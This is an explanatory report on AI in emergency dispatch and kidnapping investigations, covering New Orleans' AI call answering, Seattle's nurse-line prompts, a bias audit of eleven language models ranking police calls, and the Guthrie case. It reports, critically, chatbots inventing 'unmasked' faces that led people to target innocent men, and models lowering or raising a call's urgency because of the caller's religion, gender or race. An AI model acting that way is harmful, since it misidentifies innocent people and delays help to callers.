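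According to the rewritten story, *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* (Tyler, 2026), the software then tells callers they have reached New Orleans 911 and asks whether they are calling about the accident at a named location. Any answer other than "yes", in any language, returns them to the queue for an operator. If they say yes, the software tells them the district knows about the crash. It asks them to stay on the line if they were involved or have more information, and says they may otherwise hang up. The district records every call.

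A circle with a 200-metre radius covers about 250 suburban plots of 500 square metres, so it can easily contain another emergency. Suppose a man collapses in a flat overlooking the crash, and his wife calls 911 while all the operators are busy. Under the district's rule, the software answers because of where she is, before anyone knows why she is calling. This contradicts the statement by the district's spokesman, Jay Vise, that callers with life-threatening emergencies will always hear a human voice first.

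The "yes" question would probably catch the error. The woman would say that her husband has collapsed, and the software would return her to the queue. If she kept her original place, she would lose only the seconds it took to answer. The question also works for someone who can't speak, because the software wouldn't count silence as a "yes". Software can also recognise one word much more easily than street names, which speech models often get wrong.

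The question works less well when the caller doesn't realise there are two emergencies. Suppose a second crash happens 150 metres from the first, and the people in it are unconscious. A passing driver rings 911, hears the name of the nearest junction, says yes and hangs up. The driver answered honestly, but nobody sends help to the second crash. An operator might have discovered the second crash by asking what colour the cars were or which way they were facing.

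The first crash can also get worse. If a car catches fire ten minutes after the first report, a witness who calls about the fire will correctly say yes when asked if the call is about that crash. The instruction to stay on the line with more information is meant for this witness, but the witness has to guess that the dispatcher doesn't already know about the fire. The software could instead ask everyone who says yes whether they can see fire or anyone trapped, though this would make each of those calls a little longer.

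Location errors can put the wrong callers in the group. The software compares the phone's estimated position with the crash's recorded position, and either can be wrong. Someone at a separate crash 260 metres away would fall inside the circle if the two errors together brought the points 60 metres closer. Naming the location helps that caller only if the name is right and the caller knows the area, which a visitor on a motorway may not. The opposite error is less serious, because a repeat caller who appears to be outside the circle waits for an operator, who spends a minute on a crash the district already knows about.

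According to the district, the software handles 15 to 18 of every 20 calls about a single crash. Vise said that staff audited every call during the trial phase and that "100 percent were processed properly". IBTimes UK notes that the district did not say how it defined "processed properly".

The definition matters because an auditor could mark the call about the second crash as correct. On the recording, the software asks its question, the driver says yes and the software gives the right instructions. To find the mistake, the auditor would have to check whether another emergency was discovered nearby soon afterwards and whether the caller had been describing it. The district's 100% would be good evidence about the audited calls if staff checked this for every call, but weak evidence about missed emergencies if they checked only that the software had followed its script. Even a sound audit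 would not establish how many calls without errors are needed to show that the system is safe.

Aron Culotta and Nick Mattei, who direct a centre for AI research at Tulane University in New Orleans, point out that the software doesn't explicitly tell callers that they are talking to AI. A caller who knew might be less willing to assume that someone had understood a brief "yes, but". Mattei said the technology could be useful in "very well-contained applications". The district's rule partly fits that description, since it covers one type of incident and returns calls with unclear answers to a person.

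### Prompting the call-taker, and the Copenhagen trial

Snohomish County also uses Cora, another Aurelian tool, on 911 calls. Cora transcribes the call, logs notes and addresses, and suggests questions suited to the emergency, but never speaks to the caller. Kurt Mills, who runs the centre, told FOX 13 Seattle that it gives "checkmarks and confirmation" when call-takers have collected all the information.

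Software can also check off a step before the call-taker has finished it. The trainee in Nashville who heard "123 Main Street" and moved on had obtained an address but not verified it. If software checks off "address" at that point, a busy call-taker has less reason to ask for the cross-street. Obtaining and verifying the address should therefore have separate checkmarks.

The best evidence on whether live prompts help comes from Copenhagen, where researchers tested software from the Danish company Corti that analyses calls for signs of cardiac arrest. A person in cardiac arrest needs chest compressions within minutes, and a dispatcher who recognises the condition can tell the caller how to give them. In an earlier study, Stig Nikolaj Blomberg and colleagues ran the software on recordings of more than 108,000 emergency calls from 2014. It detected 84% of the cardiac arrests, compared with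 73% for the dispatchers who had taken the calls, and was faster, with a median time of 44 seconds compared with 54.

The researchers then ran a randomised trial on live calls between September 2018 and December 2019, and published it in *JAMA Network Open* in 2021. The software analysed 169,049 calls and flagged 5,242 as possible cardiac arrests. A computer randomly assigned each flagged call to a group in which the dispatcher saw an alert or one in which they did not. This let the researchers compare how dispatchers handled similar calls with and without an alert.

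Dispatchers who saw the alerts recognised 296 of 318 confirmed cardiac arrests (93.1%), compared with 304 of 336 (90.5%) among dispatchers who did not. A difference this small could easily be due to chance, so the trial did not show that the alerts helped.

Yet when the researchers measured the software alone, it again detected more cardiac arrests than people did. It recognised 85.0% of confirmed cases, compared with 77.5% for dispatchers without alerts. It also raised more false alarms, flagging about 26 of every 1,000 calls that did not involve a cardiac arrest, compared with about 4 for the dispatchers.

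These results are compatible because an alert can help only if the dispatcher would otherwise have missed the cardiac arrest. In flagged calls without an alert, dispatchers missed only 32 of 336 cardiac arrests. The dispatcher also has to believe the alert, and only about one in eight flagged calls was a confirmed cardiac arrest. A dispatcher who had seen several false alerts had good reason to trust the caller's account over the next alert.

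The trial tested software from 2018, and speech recognition has improved greatly since then. A current system might produce fewer false alarms, which could make dispatchers more willing to act on its alerts. But a better score on recordings would not prove that dispatchers would act on the alerts more often, because the 2018 software had already outperformed dispatchers at detecting cardiac arrests in recordings before the trial.

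Later Danish research has had the same limitation. In 2023 Jonathan Wenstrup and colleagues tested stroke-recognition software on past calls to Copenhagen's medical helpline. The software found about 63% of strokes, while call-takers had found about 53%, and a larger share of its alarms were correct. These results are promising, but the study did not test whether call-takers would recognise more strokes with the software's help.

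### Seattle's prompts towards a nurse line

In Copenhagen, the software looked for callers who needed more urgent help than they might otherwise get, so a false alarm could send an ambulance to someone who didn't need it. Seattle's Fire Department uses Corti's software on live calls to find people who may need less help, which means a false prompt can delay an ambulance for someone who needs one.

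Beekman (2026), in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*, reports that the department signed a data-sharing agreement with Corti in 2019. The department rebuilt its call-taking process around the company's software, but says it first used the AI only to check completed calls. Staff could review only a small percentage of medical calls, while the software could check many more for missed questions. A mistake in these reviews might have led to unfair feedback for a dispatcher, but it could not have delayed that patient's ambulance.

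That same year, a city technology officer warned the department about using AI on medical calls. She knew of research showing that AI could reproduce racial and gender bias, and worried about its effect on life-or-death decisions, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026). She also warned in her memo of possible bias based on accents and disabilities, according to EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026). She recommended several safeguards, including a plan to share details with the public, but the department apparently did little about them.

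In February 2022, Seattle and its ambulance contractor, American Medical Response, opened a nurse line for 911 callers with minor problems. Dispatchers transfer these callers to nurses in Texas, who can suggest a clinic or self-care, or order a taxi-style ride or an ambulance. Firehouse's *Seattle 9-1-1 Callers Sometimes Get Uber, Not Ambulance* describes the aim as reducing the strain on ambulances and hospitals. But Beekman explains in *Seattle 911 nurse line faces scrutiny over ambulance delays, lack of oversight* that the city's limits on ambulance response times don't apply to ambulances ordered through the nurse line.

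Pamela Hogan, a retired woman, called 911 that year with knee pain so severe that she couldn't stand. She had spent the day in bed, unable to eat, drink or reach the bathroom. A dispatcher transferred her to the nurse line, and she waited more than 10 hours for an ambulance. She never received care and was later found dead in her apartment. Her estate is suing. The department had not yet introduced live AI prompts, so they played no part, but her case shows what can happen when a dispatcher wrongly sends someone to the nurse line, whether or not software suggested it.

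The department added the prompts in December 2023. Corti's software monitors every medical call and sends the dispatcher a message when it classifies the call as one for the nurse line. Dispatchers can ignore the message without penalty. Nothing in the department's description suggests that the software warns dispatchers during the call if they wrongly decide to transfer a caller who needs an ambulance.

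In a 2024 Corti press release, the department's medical director, Michael Sayre, credited the technology with a 50% increase in calls sent to the nurse line. The department later corrected the figure to 32%. Sayre had also hoped that the prompts would make dispatchers more consistent, since some used the nurse line much more than others. According to a report on a 2025 symposium, he said they had not. He still considered the system validated and wanted to use it for more serious calls.

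A rise in transfers doesn't show that the prompts were right. Suppose the department had been transferring 1,000 callers a year and now transfers 1,320. If all 320 extra callers had minor problems, the prompts avoided 320 ambulance journeys. If 40 of them needed an ambulance, the prompts put those 40 people at risk, but the increase would still be 32%. Some of the increase may also be unrelated to the software, because the department says its total number of calls is rising quickly.

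### What Seattle disclosed, and when

The Seattle Times reported on the live prompts on 14 June 2026, about two weeks after the department confirmed that it had never told callers about them. Corti had advertised its work in Seattle for years, and The Urbanist, a local news site, had listed tests of Corti in its coverage of the city's AI projects. But callers had no practical way of knowing that software was listening or that it might affect whether an ambulance came.

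The department also had no figures to share on whether the AI was improving patient outcomes. Chris Lombard, an assistant chief, said the dispatcher "still has the ultimate authority" over each call. Corti likewise said its software supports clinical judgment and doesn't replace it.

In September the city council questioned the department. Fire Chief Harold Scoggins repeated that dispatchers make the final decision, but acknowledged that his staff do not track calls after transferring them, according to KIRO 7's *Humans must be in the loop* (2026). Councillor Rob Saka said people must remain involved "end to end in the journey". FireRescue1's *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* (2026) reports that city officials were also considering whether to track ambulance waiting times.

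The 2019 memo became public in November, when experts called on the city to suspend the prompts until it completed a public evaluation. NewsBreak's *Experts urge review of AI*, a summary produced partly with AI, says the city again defended the system, arguing that dispatchers make the decisions and are trained in fairness. It also reports that UW Medicine, the University of Washington's health system, is evaluating the software but has published no results or completion date. The mayor's office has promised an update in early 2027 on all the city's uses of AI.

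The city correctly says in its defence that the software only recommends transfers and a dispatcher decides on each one. But dispatchers also made these decisions before the prompts existed. If the prompts contributed to the 32% increase, as Sayre said they did, they changed what dispatchers decided. The fact that a person made the final choice doesn't show that the new decisions are better.

The department could judge the prompts using fairly ordinary evidence. It could record whether each transfer followed a prompt, then find out how long the patient waited, whether an ambulance eventually came and what condition the crew found. It could also withhold the prompt at random on some eligible calls, as the Copenhagen researchers did with their alerts. Comparing the two groups would show how many extra patients the prompts sent to the nurse line and how many of those later needed urgent care.

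Douglas Spangler and colleagues at Uppsala University in Sweden have designed a trial of a similar problem, in which several low-priority patients need an ambulance and too few are available. The dispatching nurse sees the software's risk scores in a random half of these situations. The researchers then check whether the first free ambulance went to the patient whose vital signs turned out to be the worst. Unlike a count of transfers to a nurse line, this measures whether help reached the right person.

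Seattle may have good reason to keep a nurse line. Scoggins told the council that the department has a limited number of crews and a rapidly growing number of calls, and every ambulance sent for a minor problem is unavailable for a cardiac arrest. The case for suspending the prompts doesn't extend to the nurse line, which dispatchers could keep using without them. The city would lose whatever correct transfers the prompts add, and the department hasn't measured how many there are.

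### Eleven language models and the same police call

The 2019 memo raised the possibility that AI would treat callers differently because of who they were. Nobody has published a test of this for Corti's prompts in Seattle, but researchers have tested general-purpose language models on invented police calls. For *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (May 2026), Guey, Zhang and colleagues asked 11 models to rank such calls by urgency. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.2.

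Each model read a written transcript and chose one of five priority levels. The lowest meant that no officer needed to attend, and the highest was for rare dangers that call for specialist staff. The researchers wrote 15 scenarios, ranging from a woman asking for directions to a man holding colleagues hostage with a knife. Each scenario had two versions that differed in one detail:

- In five scenarios, one version gave a person Islamic dress or a Muslim name, and the other gave no sign of religion.
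- In five, the caller, victim or suspect was a woman in one version and a man in the other.
- In five, the caller described the suspect as a Black man in one version and did not mention race in the other.

The models rated every version 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin Chinese, producing 19,800 answers. If a model rated one version higher than the other on average, the added detail was the likely cause, because the transcripts were otherwise identical.

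In six scenarios involving violence in progress, such as a stabbing or a hostage-taking, the details made almost no difference, changing the priority by an average of 0.015 of a level. The average difference was 0.207 in the other nine scenarios, which were ambiguous. A difference of 0.2 could mean that the model moved a call by one full level in one reading out of five. Religious cues had the largest average effect, at 0.193 of a level across all their scenarios, followed by gender at 0.117 and race at 0.082.

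Some individual changes were much larger than these averages. In one scenario, a man with a backpack had been standing near a monument for half an hour. Claude rated the Mandarin version two levels less urgent when the man appeared to be Muslim. Across the models, a report of a man leaving a bag at an underground station received a higher priority when he appeared to be Muslim. The models therefore didn't simply treat Muslims as more dangerous, and a test using only one of these scenarios would have been misleading.

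In another scenario, a caller had just got home after a man followed them for several blocks. When the caller described the man as Black, the models rated the English call an average of 0.22 priority levels lower, so a caller who described him accurately might wait longer for the police. The models also gave these calls a higher priority when the caller was a woman.

The language of the call also mattered. The average effect of gender was about twice as large in Mandarin as in English, while the effect of race was about twice as large in English as in Mandarin. A call centre that tested a model only in English could miss a problem affecting callers who use another language. The choice of model could also make a large difference. DeepSeek's average change was 0.269 of a level, about eight times that of Llama 4 Maverick.

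A kidnapping may be obvious from the first sentence of a call, as in the hostage scenarios, or the call may begin with a report that a man is following a girl. The audit suggests that irrelevant details are most likely to affect unclear calls like the second. People are also less reliable with unclear calls. Guey and colleagues cite a study of 515,155 police calls in which staff correctly classified 93% of incidents in progress and 83% of other incidents. But the audit didn't test human dispatchers on the same transcripts, so it can't show whether the models were more or less biased than people.

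The models read the invented calls as clean text, without the background noise, interruptions or accents of real calls. Accents were one of the main concerns in Seattle. The models also had to answer at once in a single word, while a call-taker could ask what was in the bag or whether the man was still outside. Such questions could reduce the bias by making an ambiguous call clearer, but transcription errors on a real call could increase it by making the call harder to understand.

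The 30 readings of each version also covered only about ten distinct texts, each read three times, because the researchers changed only the opening and closing phrases, using ten pairs. They set the models to give the most predictable answer, so repeated readings of the same text added little new information. This can make the evidence for a difference on a single scenario look stronger than it is.

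Another weakness of the race comparison is that the suspect is a Black man in one version and has no stated race in the other. The model might have reacted to the extra description rather than to the race itself. A version with a white suspect would help separate the two explanations.

A call centre could still use the method despite these problems. The researchers have published their scenarios and code, so a centre could replace the invented calls with versions of its own ambiguous calls and test the exact product it plans to buy. For software that listens to audio, it could record speakers with different accents reading the same call. Seattle could test Corti's software this way, without involving live patients, to see whether the same words produce a nurse-line prompt for one speaker but not for another.

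## Acting on uncertain leads when a kidnapped person is in danger

A call-taker who doubts an urgency score can ask the caller another question, but a kidnapping victim may have no phone or be unable to speak safely. Police often have to choose between acting on a doubtful lead and checking it while the danger grows.

Police rarely know how much time they have. In a 2006 study for Washington State's attorney general, Katherine Brown, Robert Keppel and colleagues examined cases in which a child was abducted and murdered. In 76% of them, the child was dead within three hours. That figure doesn't apply to child abductions in general, because the study covered only murders, but it shows that police may have only an hour or two if a kidnapper intends to kill. Delay can also be fatal when the kidnapper has no such intention, for example if the victim needs daily medicine.

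A family may report a kidnapping in good faith and be mistaken. A teenager may have run away, an adult may have chosen to leave, or a fraudster may have imitated a relative's voice. Police might then find a phone exactly where the software placed it and still misunderstand what happened.

### Who can release a phone's location

In an emergency, American police can ask a phone company for a phone's location without a warrant. An officer describes the danger, and the company's staff decide whether to release the data. In June 2007 a man abducted 18-year-old Kelsey Smith from a shop's car park in Kansas. Her phone company took four days to release its location data, and searchers found her body soon afterwards. The man had probably killed her on the first day, so a faster release might not have saved her. Kansas and many other states later passed laws that require companies to release the data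 in such emergencies.

Quick disclosure also helps people who impersonate the police. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customers' details to hackers who sent forged emergency requests. Staff could catch many forgeries by ringing the police force back on a published number, though this would delay disclosure by a few minutes.

In Britain, an independent office normally approves police requests for phone records, but a senior officer can approve urgent ones. Rules on other tools also have emergency exceptions. For example, the European Union's ban on live face recognition by police has one for finding abduction victims.

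New Zealand has shortened the wait for location data with a tool called Device Location Information, which police began using in August 2025 in place of manual requests to mobile operators. According to NZ Police's *Seconds count* (2025), emergency services can use the tool to find someone who can't or won't say where they are, if this is necessary to prevent or lessen a serious threat to somebody's life or health. The announcement doesn't specify who must approve each search.

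In the tool's first days, police used it to look for a person with an intellectual disability who had gone missing in the rain in Matamata, leaving a tracking device at home. Officers found the person in a park, and the person was home 37 minutes after the family's report. The tool also helped police find someone who had crashed a car in Piha. Neither case was a kidnapping, and nobody was trying to hide the phone, whereas a kidnapper may switch it off or throw it away. Requesting the location faster also doesn't make the network's estimate more precise.

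### What police knew in three rescues

In 2026 a woman in Atlanta rang 911 several times during an alleged kidnapping, but each call dropped. A call centre supervisor used RapidSOS software to open a text chat with her. The woman sent a location pin and the make and model of the vehicle, according to WSB-TV (2026). Officers found her and two children within two minutes, and police took a man into custody.

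The police had little uncertainty to deal with. The victim was using the phone herself, so its location was hers, and the reading was moments old. Her description would have let officers recognise the vehicle even if the location was off by 50 metres. Call-takers had also heard crying, which supported her account that she was in danger.

At about 3:45 one morning, another agency told police in Galt, California, that a kidnapping suspect and victim might be in the city. Officers used license plate readers to find the suspect's vehicle in about five minutes, but the suspect was alone, according to CBS News' *Galt police credit Flock system with locating kidnapping suspect, victim*. Officers then searched the area and found the victim.

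The plate readers had correctly located the vehicle, but the police still had to find the victim. Luckily, she was close by. If the suspect had left her in a house across the city, the police would have made an arrest without knowing where she was. Earlier plate readings might have shown which neighbourhoods the vehicle had passed through, but they would not have identified the house.

In July 2026, police in Florida were looking for a child under ten and a woman wanted for kidnapping. Plate readers showed that her car was near Dothan, Alabama. Officers there used drones, a description and the camera pictures to find the red Nissan, then stopped it on the road. The child was inside, according to *Ala. police say drones, LPRs helped recover reportedly abducted Fla. child* (Robinson, 2026). The plate readers narrowed the search and the drones found the car, but police confirmed where the child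 was only when they stopped it.

These three cases can't provide an error rate because they are solved cases that police and suppliers chose to publicise. If police never find a victim, they may never learn that a house they ruled out was the right one. A force could measure its errors by recording every search before anyone knows the result, then adding what officers found. It would also need to recheck its records of old searches whenever a victim's true location became known.

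### Entering now or checking first

Suppose a lead gives a 50% chance that a kidnapped woman is in a particular house. To compare the choices, suppose also that a rescue is worth 100 points, forcing entry into the wrong house loses 60, and doing nothing scores zero. These values are invented.

If officers enter at once, they have an even chance of gaining 100 points or losing 60. The average is 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60 = 20 points, so entering is better than doing nothing.

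Now suppose officers can first make a check that is right 90% of the time, whether or not she is there. They enter only if the result is positive. There are four possible outcomes:

- She is there and the check is positive (45%). Officers rescue her, which adds 45 points to the average.
- She is there and the check is negative (5%). Officers leave her in the house, which counts as zero.
- She isn't there and the check is positive (5%). Officers enter the wrong house, which takes 3 points off the average.
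- She isn't there and the check is negative (45%). Officers stay out, which counts as zero.

If the check takes no time, checking first is therefore worth 42 points, more than twice the 20 points for entering at once. If the delay reduces the rescue's value by a fraction *d*, checking is worth 45 × (1 − *d*) − 3 points, so it is the better choice unless the delay reduces that value by more than about 49%.

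To turn that share into a time limit, a commander must estimate how fast the danger is growing. If a rescue loses 10 points of its value every hour, officers can spend almost five hours on the check, but if it loses 10 points every minute, they have less than five minutes.

The other rows in this table each change one number from the original example.

| Situation | Enter now | Check first, with no delay | Loss from delay at which checking stops being the best choice |
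|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 20 | 42 | 49% |
| 20% chance that she is there | −28 | 13 | 73% |
| 80% chance that she is there | 68 | 71 | 4% |
| 90% chance that she is there | 84 | 80 | Entering now is already better |
| The check is right 70% of the time | 20 | 26 | 17% |
| A wrong entry costs 200 | −50 | 35 | 78% |

When there is a 90% chance that she is there, even an instant check makes the outcome worse if officers always follow it, because entering is still worth 20 points after a negative result lowers the chance to 50%. A commander who would be right to enter whatever the result has no reason to wait for it.

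The decision also depends on how much harm is assigned to a wrong entry. If that harm is set at 60, entering is better than doing nothing when the chance that she is there is above 37.5%. If it is set at 200, the chance must be above 67%. Two commanders who agree about the evidence could therefore disagree about the raid because one gives more weight to the harm it could do to strangers.

### What the calculation leaves out

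The calculation counts every entry into the right house as a rescue, but a kidnapper who hears the door break may kill the victim. Suppose the victim is killed in one correct entry out of five, and each death counts as a loss of 100 points. A correct entry is then worth 60 points on average. Entering at once averages zero points, while checking first averages 24 before any deduction for delay. A raid on the wrong house can also endanger the victim if the kidnapper is next door and sees the police arrive.

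Even when police go to the right address for a good reason, they may harm someone they came to protect. This happened in January 2026 during a home invasion, not a kidnapping, when a Phoenix police officer shot and killed Christian Diaz, who was holding the suspect down. KJZZ's *Wrongful death lawsuit filed by family of man mistakenly killed* (2026) reports that his family alleges the officer fired within one second of giving a command. The county attorney declined to charge the officer and called Diaz a hero for defending his family.

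The calculation also assumes that there is a victim to find. In a hoax known as swatting, someone reports a false emergency to send armed police to another person's home. Cree (2026), in *Paralyzed man seeks $176M for deputies’ fatal shooting*, reports on a Tucson man who survived a shooting by deputies but was left paralysed. He plans to sue Pima County, alleging that officials ignored warnings that hackers were targeting him with swatting threats. If a kidnapping report is a hoax, police will not find a victim at any house, however precisely the caller describes it.

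The 90% figure applies only to an independent check. The four approvals before the raid on Ruby Johnson's house in Denver were not independent. A check that relies on the original lead takes time and leaves the chance that the lead is right at 50%. Seeing the suspect's car outside could raise that chance, unless the car was the reason police suspected the house.

Officers also have more choices than the calculation includes. They can watch the house, block the road and move neighbours to safety while colleagues make the check. This makes it harder for a kidnapper to take the victim elsewhere, so the same delay is less dangerous for the victim.

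### The search for Nancy Guthrie

Nancy Guthrie, the 84-year-old mother of the American television presenter Savannah Guthrie, disappeared from her home near Tucson, Arizona, early on 1 February 2026. She left behind medicine she needed every day. According to the timeline in IBTimes Australia's *Nancy Guthrie Case Nears 10 Months With No Suspect*, her doorbell camera disconnected at 1:47 a.m., and its software detected a person at 2:12. At 2:28 her pacemaker's app lost contact with her phone, which was still in the house, so tracking the phone would have led police only to her home.

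Sheriff Chris Nanos first said the doorbell video was gone. Guthrie had no paid subscription, so the system had overwritten the data, according to WBHM's *How the FBI might have gotten inaccessible camera footage*. But on 10 February the FBI released video of a masked person at her door, wearing gloves and a backpack and carrying a holstered handgun. FBI director Kash Patel said investigators had recovered it from "residual data located in backend systems". They had asked Google, which makes the camera, for help, according to IBTimes UK's *Expert Claims New FBI Tech Tools Hold The Solution*.

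The first answer was a false negative because some of the video that investigators had failed to find in the usual way still existed elsewhere. According to Moorman's *Nancy Guthrie case*, Patel said in July that investigators might have lost valuable footage because the FBI became involved late. In any suspected kidnapping, police can immediately ask a camera company to preserve whatever it has, even if the customer's account shows no recording.

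Investigators also searched for the pacemaker, which sends out a Bluetooth signal every two to three minutes. A helicopter carried a receiver slowly over the area at low altitude. An expert told CBS News that he had extended the detection range to about 800 feet (240 metres) in a test at his home. At that range, a helicopter passing directly over the pacemaker could detect it for at most about 490 metres. To be sure of catching a signal, it would have to spend three minutes covering that distance, flying at about 10 kilometres an hour.

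Detecting the pacemaker's signal would have been strong evidence of where Guthrie was, because a kidnapper can't throw away a pacemaker as easily as a phone. It would not have shown that she was alive. Finding no signal would have proved little, since walls could have blocked it or she could have been outside the search area. Officials have not publicly confirmed that the flight produced a useful lead.

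By late November 2026, investigators had not named a suspect and were still analysing DNA, including some from the house that they hadn't matched to anyone known to have been inside. IBTimes Australia's *Nancy Guthrie Latest* reports that authorities believe two early ransom notes probably came from the abductors. The second note claimed that Guthrie had died. Morgan Wright, a cybercrime specialist outside the investigation, doubts that the ransom messages were genuine, because real kidnappers would be unlikely to send demands to news outlets. CP24's *Authorities rule out new ransom note as not credible* (2026) reports that investigators also examined a ransom text they learned of on 28 September and found it not credible.

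### Why AI can't recover a covered face

When the FBI released the doorbell video, people on X asked xAI's chatbot Grok to remove the suspect's mask. Gizmodo's *World’s Dumbest People Think They Can Solve the Nancy Guthrie Ransom Case* (2026) describes one result as a random human face. The man who posted it called it "better than nothing", but it was arguably worse, because people could mistake the face for the suspect's.

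The mask hid part of the man's face from the camera, so many different faces could have produced exactly the same video. An image generator fills in the hidden part with features that look plausible, based on the pictures it was trained on. A second attempt may produce a different face, and nothing in the video can show whether either is right.

Wright contrasts this with the case of a child abuse suspect who had disguised his face in photographs with a swirl effect. Investigators could reverse the effect because it moved the pixels without destroying them, he explains in IBTimes UK's *Inside the Deep Web Hunt*. Doorbell cameras may also lose detail in the uncovered parts of a face, because they compress video heavily to save storage and bandwidth.

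Wright suggests that investigators use the camera footage to calculate the intruder's height from fixed features of the porch and to study how he moves. This might rule some people out, although many others would still fit.

An invented face can do more harm once someone connects it to a real person. If police put it through face-recognition software, they could still get a ranked list of real people who resemble it. In January 2026, X users asked Grok to "unmask" the immigration agent who had shot Renee Good in Minneapolis, and the resulting picture circulated with the name Steve Grove. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) reported that at least two men with that name, neither connected to the shooting, became targets of public anger. Nobody had established where the name came from, so the picture may only have made an existing rumour more convincing.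 Hany Farid, who studies digital images at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that AI enhancement tends to "hallucinate facial details".

False pictures can also make a real suspect look innocent. After the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in 2025, people compared AI-enhanced images with the man police had arrested. When the faces didn't match, some claimed a conspiracy, although the software had added false details.

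### People suspected in the Guthrie case

Social media users targeted Dominic Evans, a Tucson teacher, though no AI picture is known to have played a part. He played in a band with Guthrie's son-in-law, and users claimed that his build, facial hair and a supposed tattoo matched the man in the video, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Nancy Guthrie Search Echoes 'Sinister' Idaho Murders 'TikTok Chaos'* (2026). Strangers came to his street and livestreamed his house. Evans told reporters that investigators had spoken with him for about 40 minutes and had not contacted him in the two weeks since, according to Newser's *Teacher Vilified by Online Sherlocks in Guthrie Case* (2026). Sheriff Nanos called what Evans was going through "horrible". A podcaster also named Guthrie's son-in-law as a suspect, though KJZZ (2026) reports that the sheriff's office did not consider him one.

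Sheriff's deputies had detained some of the people who came under suspicion. On 10 February, deputies stopped Carlos Palazuelos south of Tucson. He alleges in a legal claim that they arrested him at gunpoint and held him in a patrol car for seven to eight hours while they searched a house in Rio Rico, about 60 miles from Tucson. They released him without charge. Daniel Maddox, who was in the house playing video games with headphones on, says he came out of his room to find several deputies pointing guns at him, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Men briefly detained in Guthrie case file $3.5M claim against sheriff’s department*.

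The two men and the owner of the house are seeking a combined $3.25 million. ABC15's *Man detained in Guthrie case files notice of claim* (2026) reports that they allege the search warrant rested on "false or baseless evidence". Palazuelos also says that strangers have followed and photographed his family since he was detained. The sheriff's department declined to comment on the claim and pointed to the sheriff's statements that nobody has been cleared. According to other reports, authorities have cleared Guthrie's relatives, and Palazuelos's lawyer objects that his client has received no similar statement.

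The public can't judge whether deputies had good reason for the search, because the affidavit behind the warrant was still sealed in December 2026. The affidavit would show what deputies told the judge, including any doubts they disclosed about the lead. Palazuelos has petitioned for formal clearance and wants the warrant unsealed, according to Hindustan Times' *Man detained and released in Nancy Guthrie case*. The search may have followed a tip, a phone record or something else, and no public evidence suggests AI was involved.

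### Cloned voices and faked kidnappings

Before paying a ransom, a family needs proof of life, meaning evidence that the kidnapper has the victim and that the victim is alive. A phone call or a photograph of the hostage with that day's newspaper used to be enough, according to a former law enforcement officer interviewed by Connecticut Public (2026). Savannah Guthrie asked for proof that her mother was alive but said voices and images are now easy to manipulate. Heith Janke, who leads the FBI in Phoenix, said investigators could no longer rely on a video alone, according to Fortune (2026).

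A fraudster can use AI to copy a person's voice and demand a ransom while that person is safe. In January 2023, Jennifer DeStefano, who lives in Arizona, answered a call and heard what she believed was her 15-year-old daughter crying. A man demanded $1 million, then reduced it to $50,000. While DeStefano kept him talking, people around her called 911 and her husband, and within minutes they established that her daughter was safe. DeStefano later told a US Senate subcommittee that the callers had used AI to copy her daughter's voice, but no published analysis of the call confirms this.

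Recognising a relative's voice on a kidnapping call is weak evidence that the call is real. Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid reported in *Scientific Reports* in 2025 that listeners judged an AI clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. At that rate, if a family thinks a call is equally likely to be real or fake, recognising the voice would raise the chance that it is real to only about 56%, even if they would always recognise the real voice. The listeners weren't relatives of the speakers, so a parent might do better, though probably not while a stranger is threatening their child.

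In December 2025 the FBI warned that criminals were also altering photographs from social media to use as false proof of life. It advised people to look for missing scars or tattoos and odd body proportions, and to save a copy, because some criminals send pictures that soon disappear. It also recommended agreeing on a code word with relatives and trying to contact the supposed victim before paying. For 2024 the FBI recorded 357 complaints about "emergency" scams, with losses of about $2.7 million. That category includes other stories, such as a grandchild in jail, and doesn't show how many callers used a cloned voice. Many victims probably never report the crime.

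The best of these checks is to reach the supposed victim another way. If the daughter answers her own phone from school and can talk normally, the kidnapping claim is almost certainly false. If she doesn't answer, the family learns much less, because she may be in class with her phone off. Police should not dismiss a call because the victim doesn't give the code word, since a frightened person may forget it. Emergency phone data can help officers decide which school or street to visit first.

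### The Yahalomi case

A disappearance can look like a kidnapping until investigators learn what the missing person was planning. Mali Yahalomi and her daughter Liel, from Israel, disappeared in Vienna in August 2026, and police in several countries joined the search. Before leaving, the women had reportedly asked Google's chatbot Gemini how to move abroad without being traced and how to stop a phone revealing its location.

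Investigators used a mother and daughter's chatbot history, alongside other evidence, to trace them, according to IBTimes UK's *Mother and Daughter Asked AI How to Disappear Without a Trace*, which cites Israeli media. The women had reportedly bought a phone in the Czech Republic and travelled through Germany before going to South America. Police found them safe on an intercity bus in Buenos Aires on 16 August. The women told an Israeli police representative that they had left voluntarily and that nobody had threatened them.

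The chatbot history was useful because it suggested that the women had planned to leave and where they might have gone, but it could not by itself rule out a kidnapping. Someone else could have typed the questions on the women's device, or the women could have planned to leave and then met someone dangerous on the way. Police could not be reasonably sure until they had found the women and spoken to them.

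People escaping a violent partner might ask a chatbot the same questions. If police found them and told their family where they were, it could put them in danger. The Yahalomis said they wanted to cut contact with their family. When police find a missing adult who left by choice, they can tell relatives that the person is safe and withhold the location unless the person agrees to share it.

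## What human oversight requires, and how it fails

Agencies that use AI in emergency work usually promise that a person makes the final decision, as Seattle did when its council asked about the nurse-line prompts. But a judge and three other people approved the search of Ruby Johnson's house, and a prosecutor's office and a judge approved the arrest of Angela Lipps. None of them caught the mistakes. A person can prevent harm only if they see the problem in time, have something to check the information against and can stop what happens next.

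### Approving, interrupting and reviewing

A person can oversee an AI system by approving its actions in advance, watching it work and interrupting it, or reviewing what it did afterwards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses similar categories. A person is "in the loop" if they approve each decision, "on the loop" if they monitor the system and step in when something looks wrong, and "over the loop" if they set its objectives and review its overall performance.

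| Form of oversight | Tasks that leave enough time | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | Arresting someone after a face match, entering a house, broadcasting an alert, moving a caller to a nurse line | Live transcription and translation, where approving each sentence would hold up the call |
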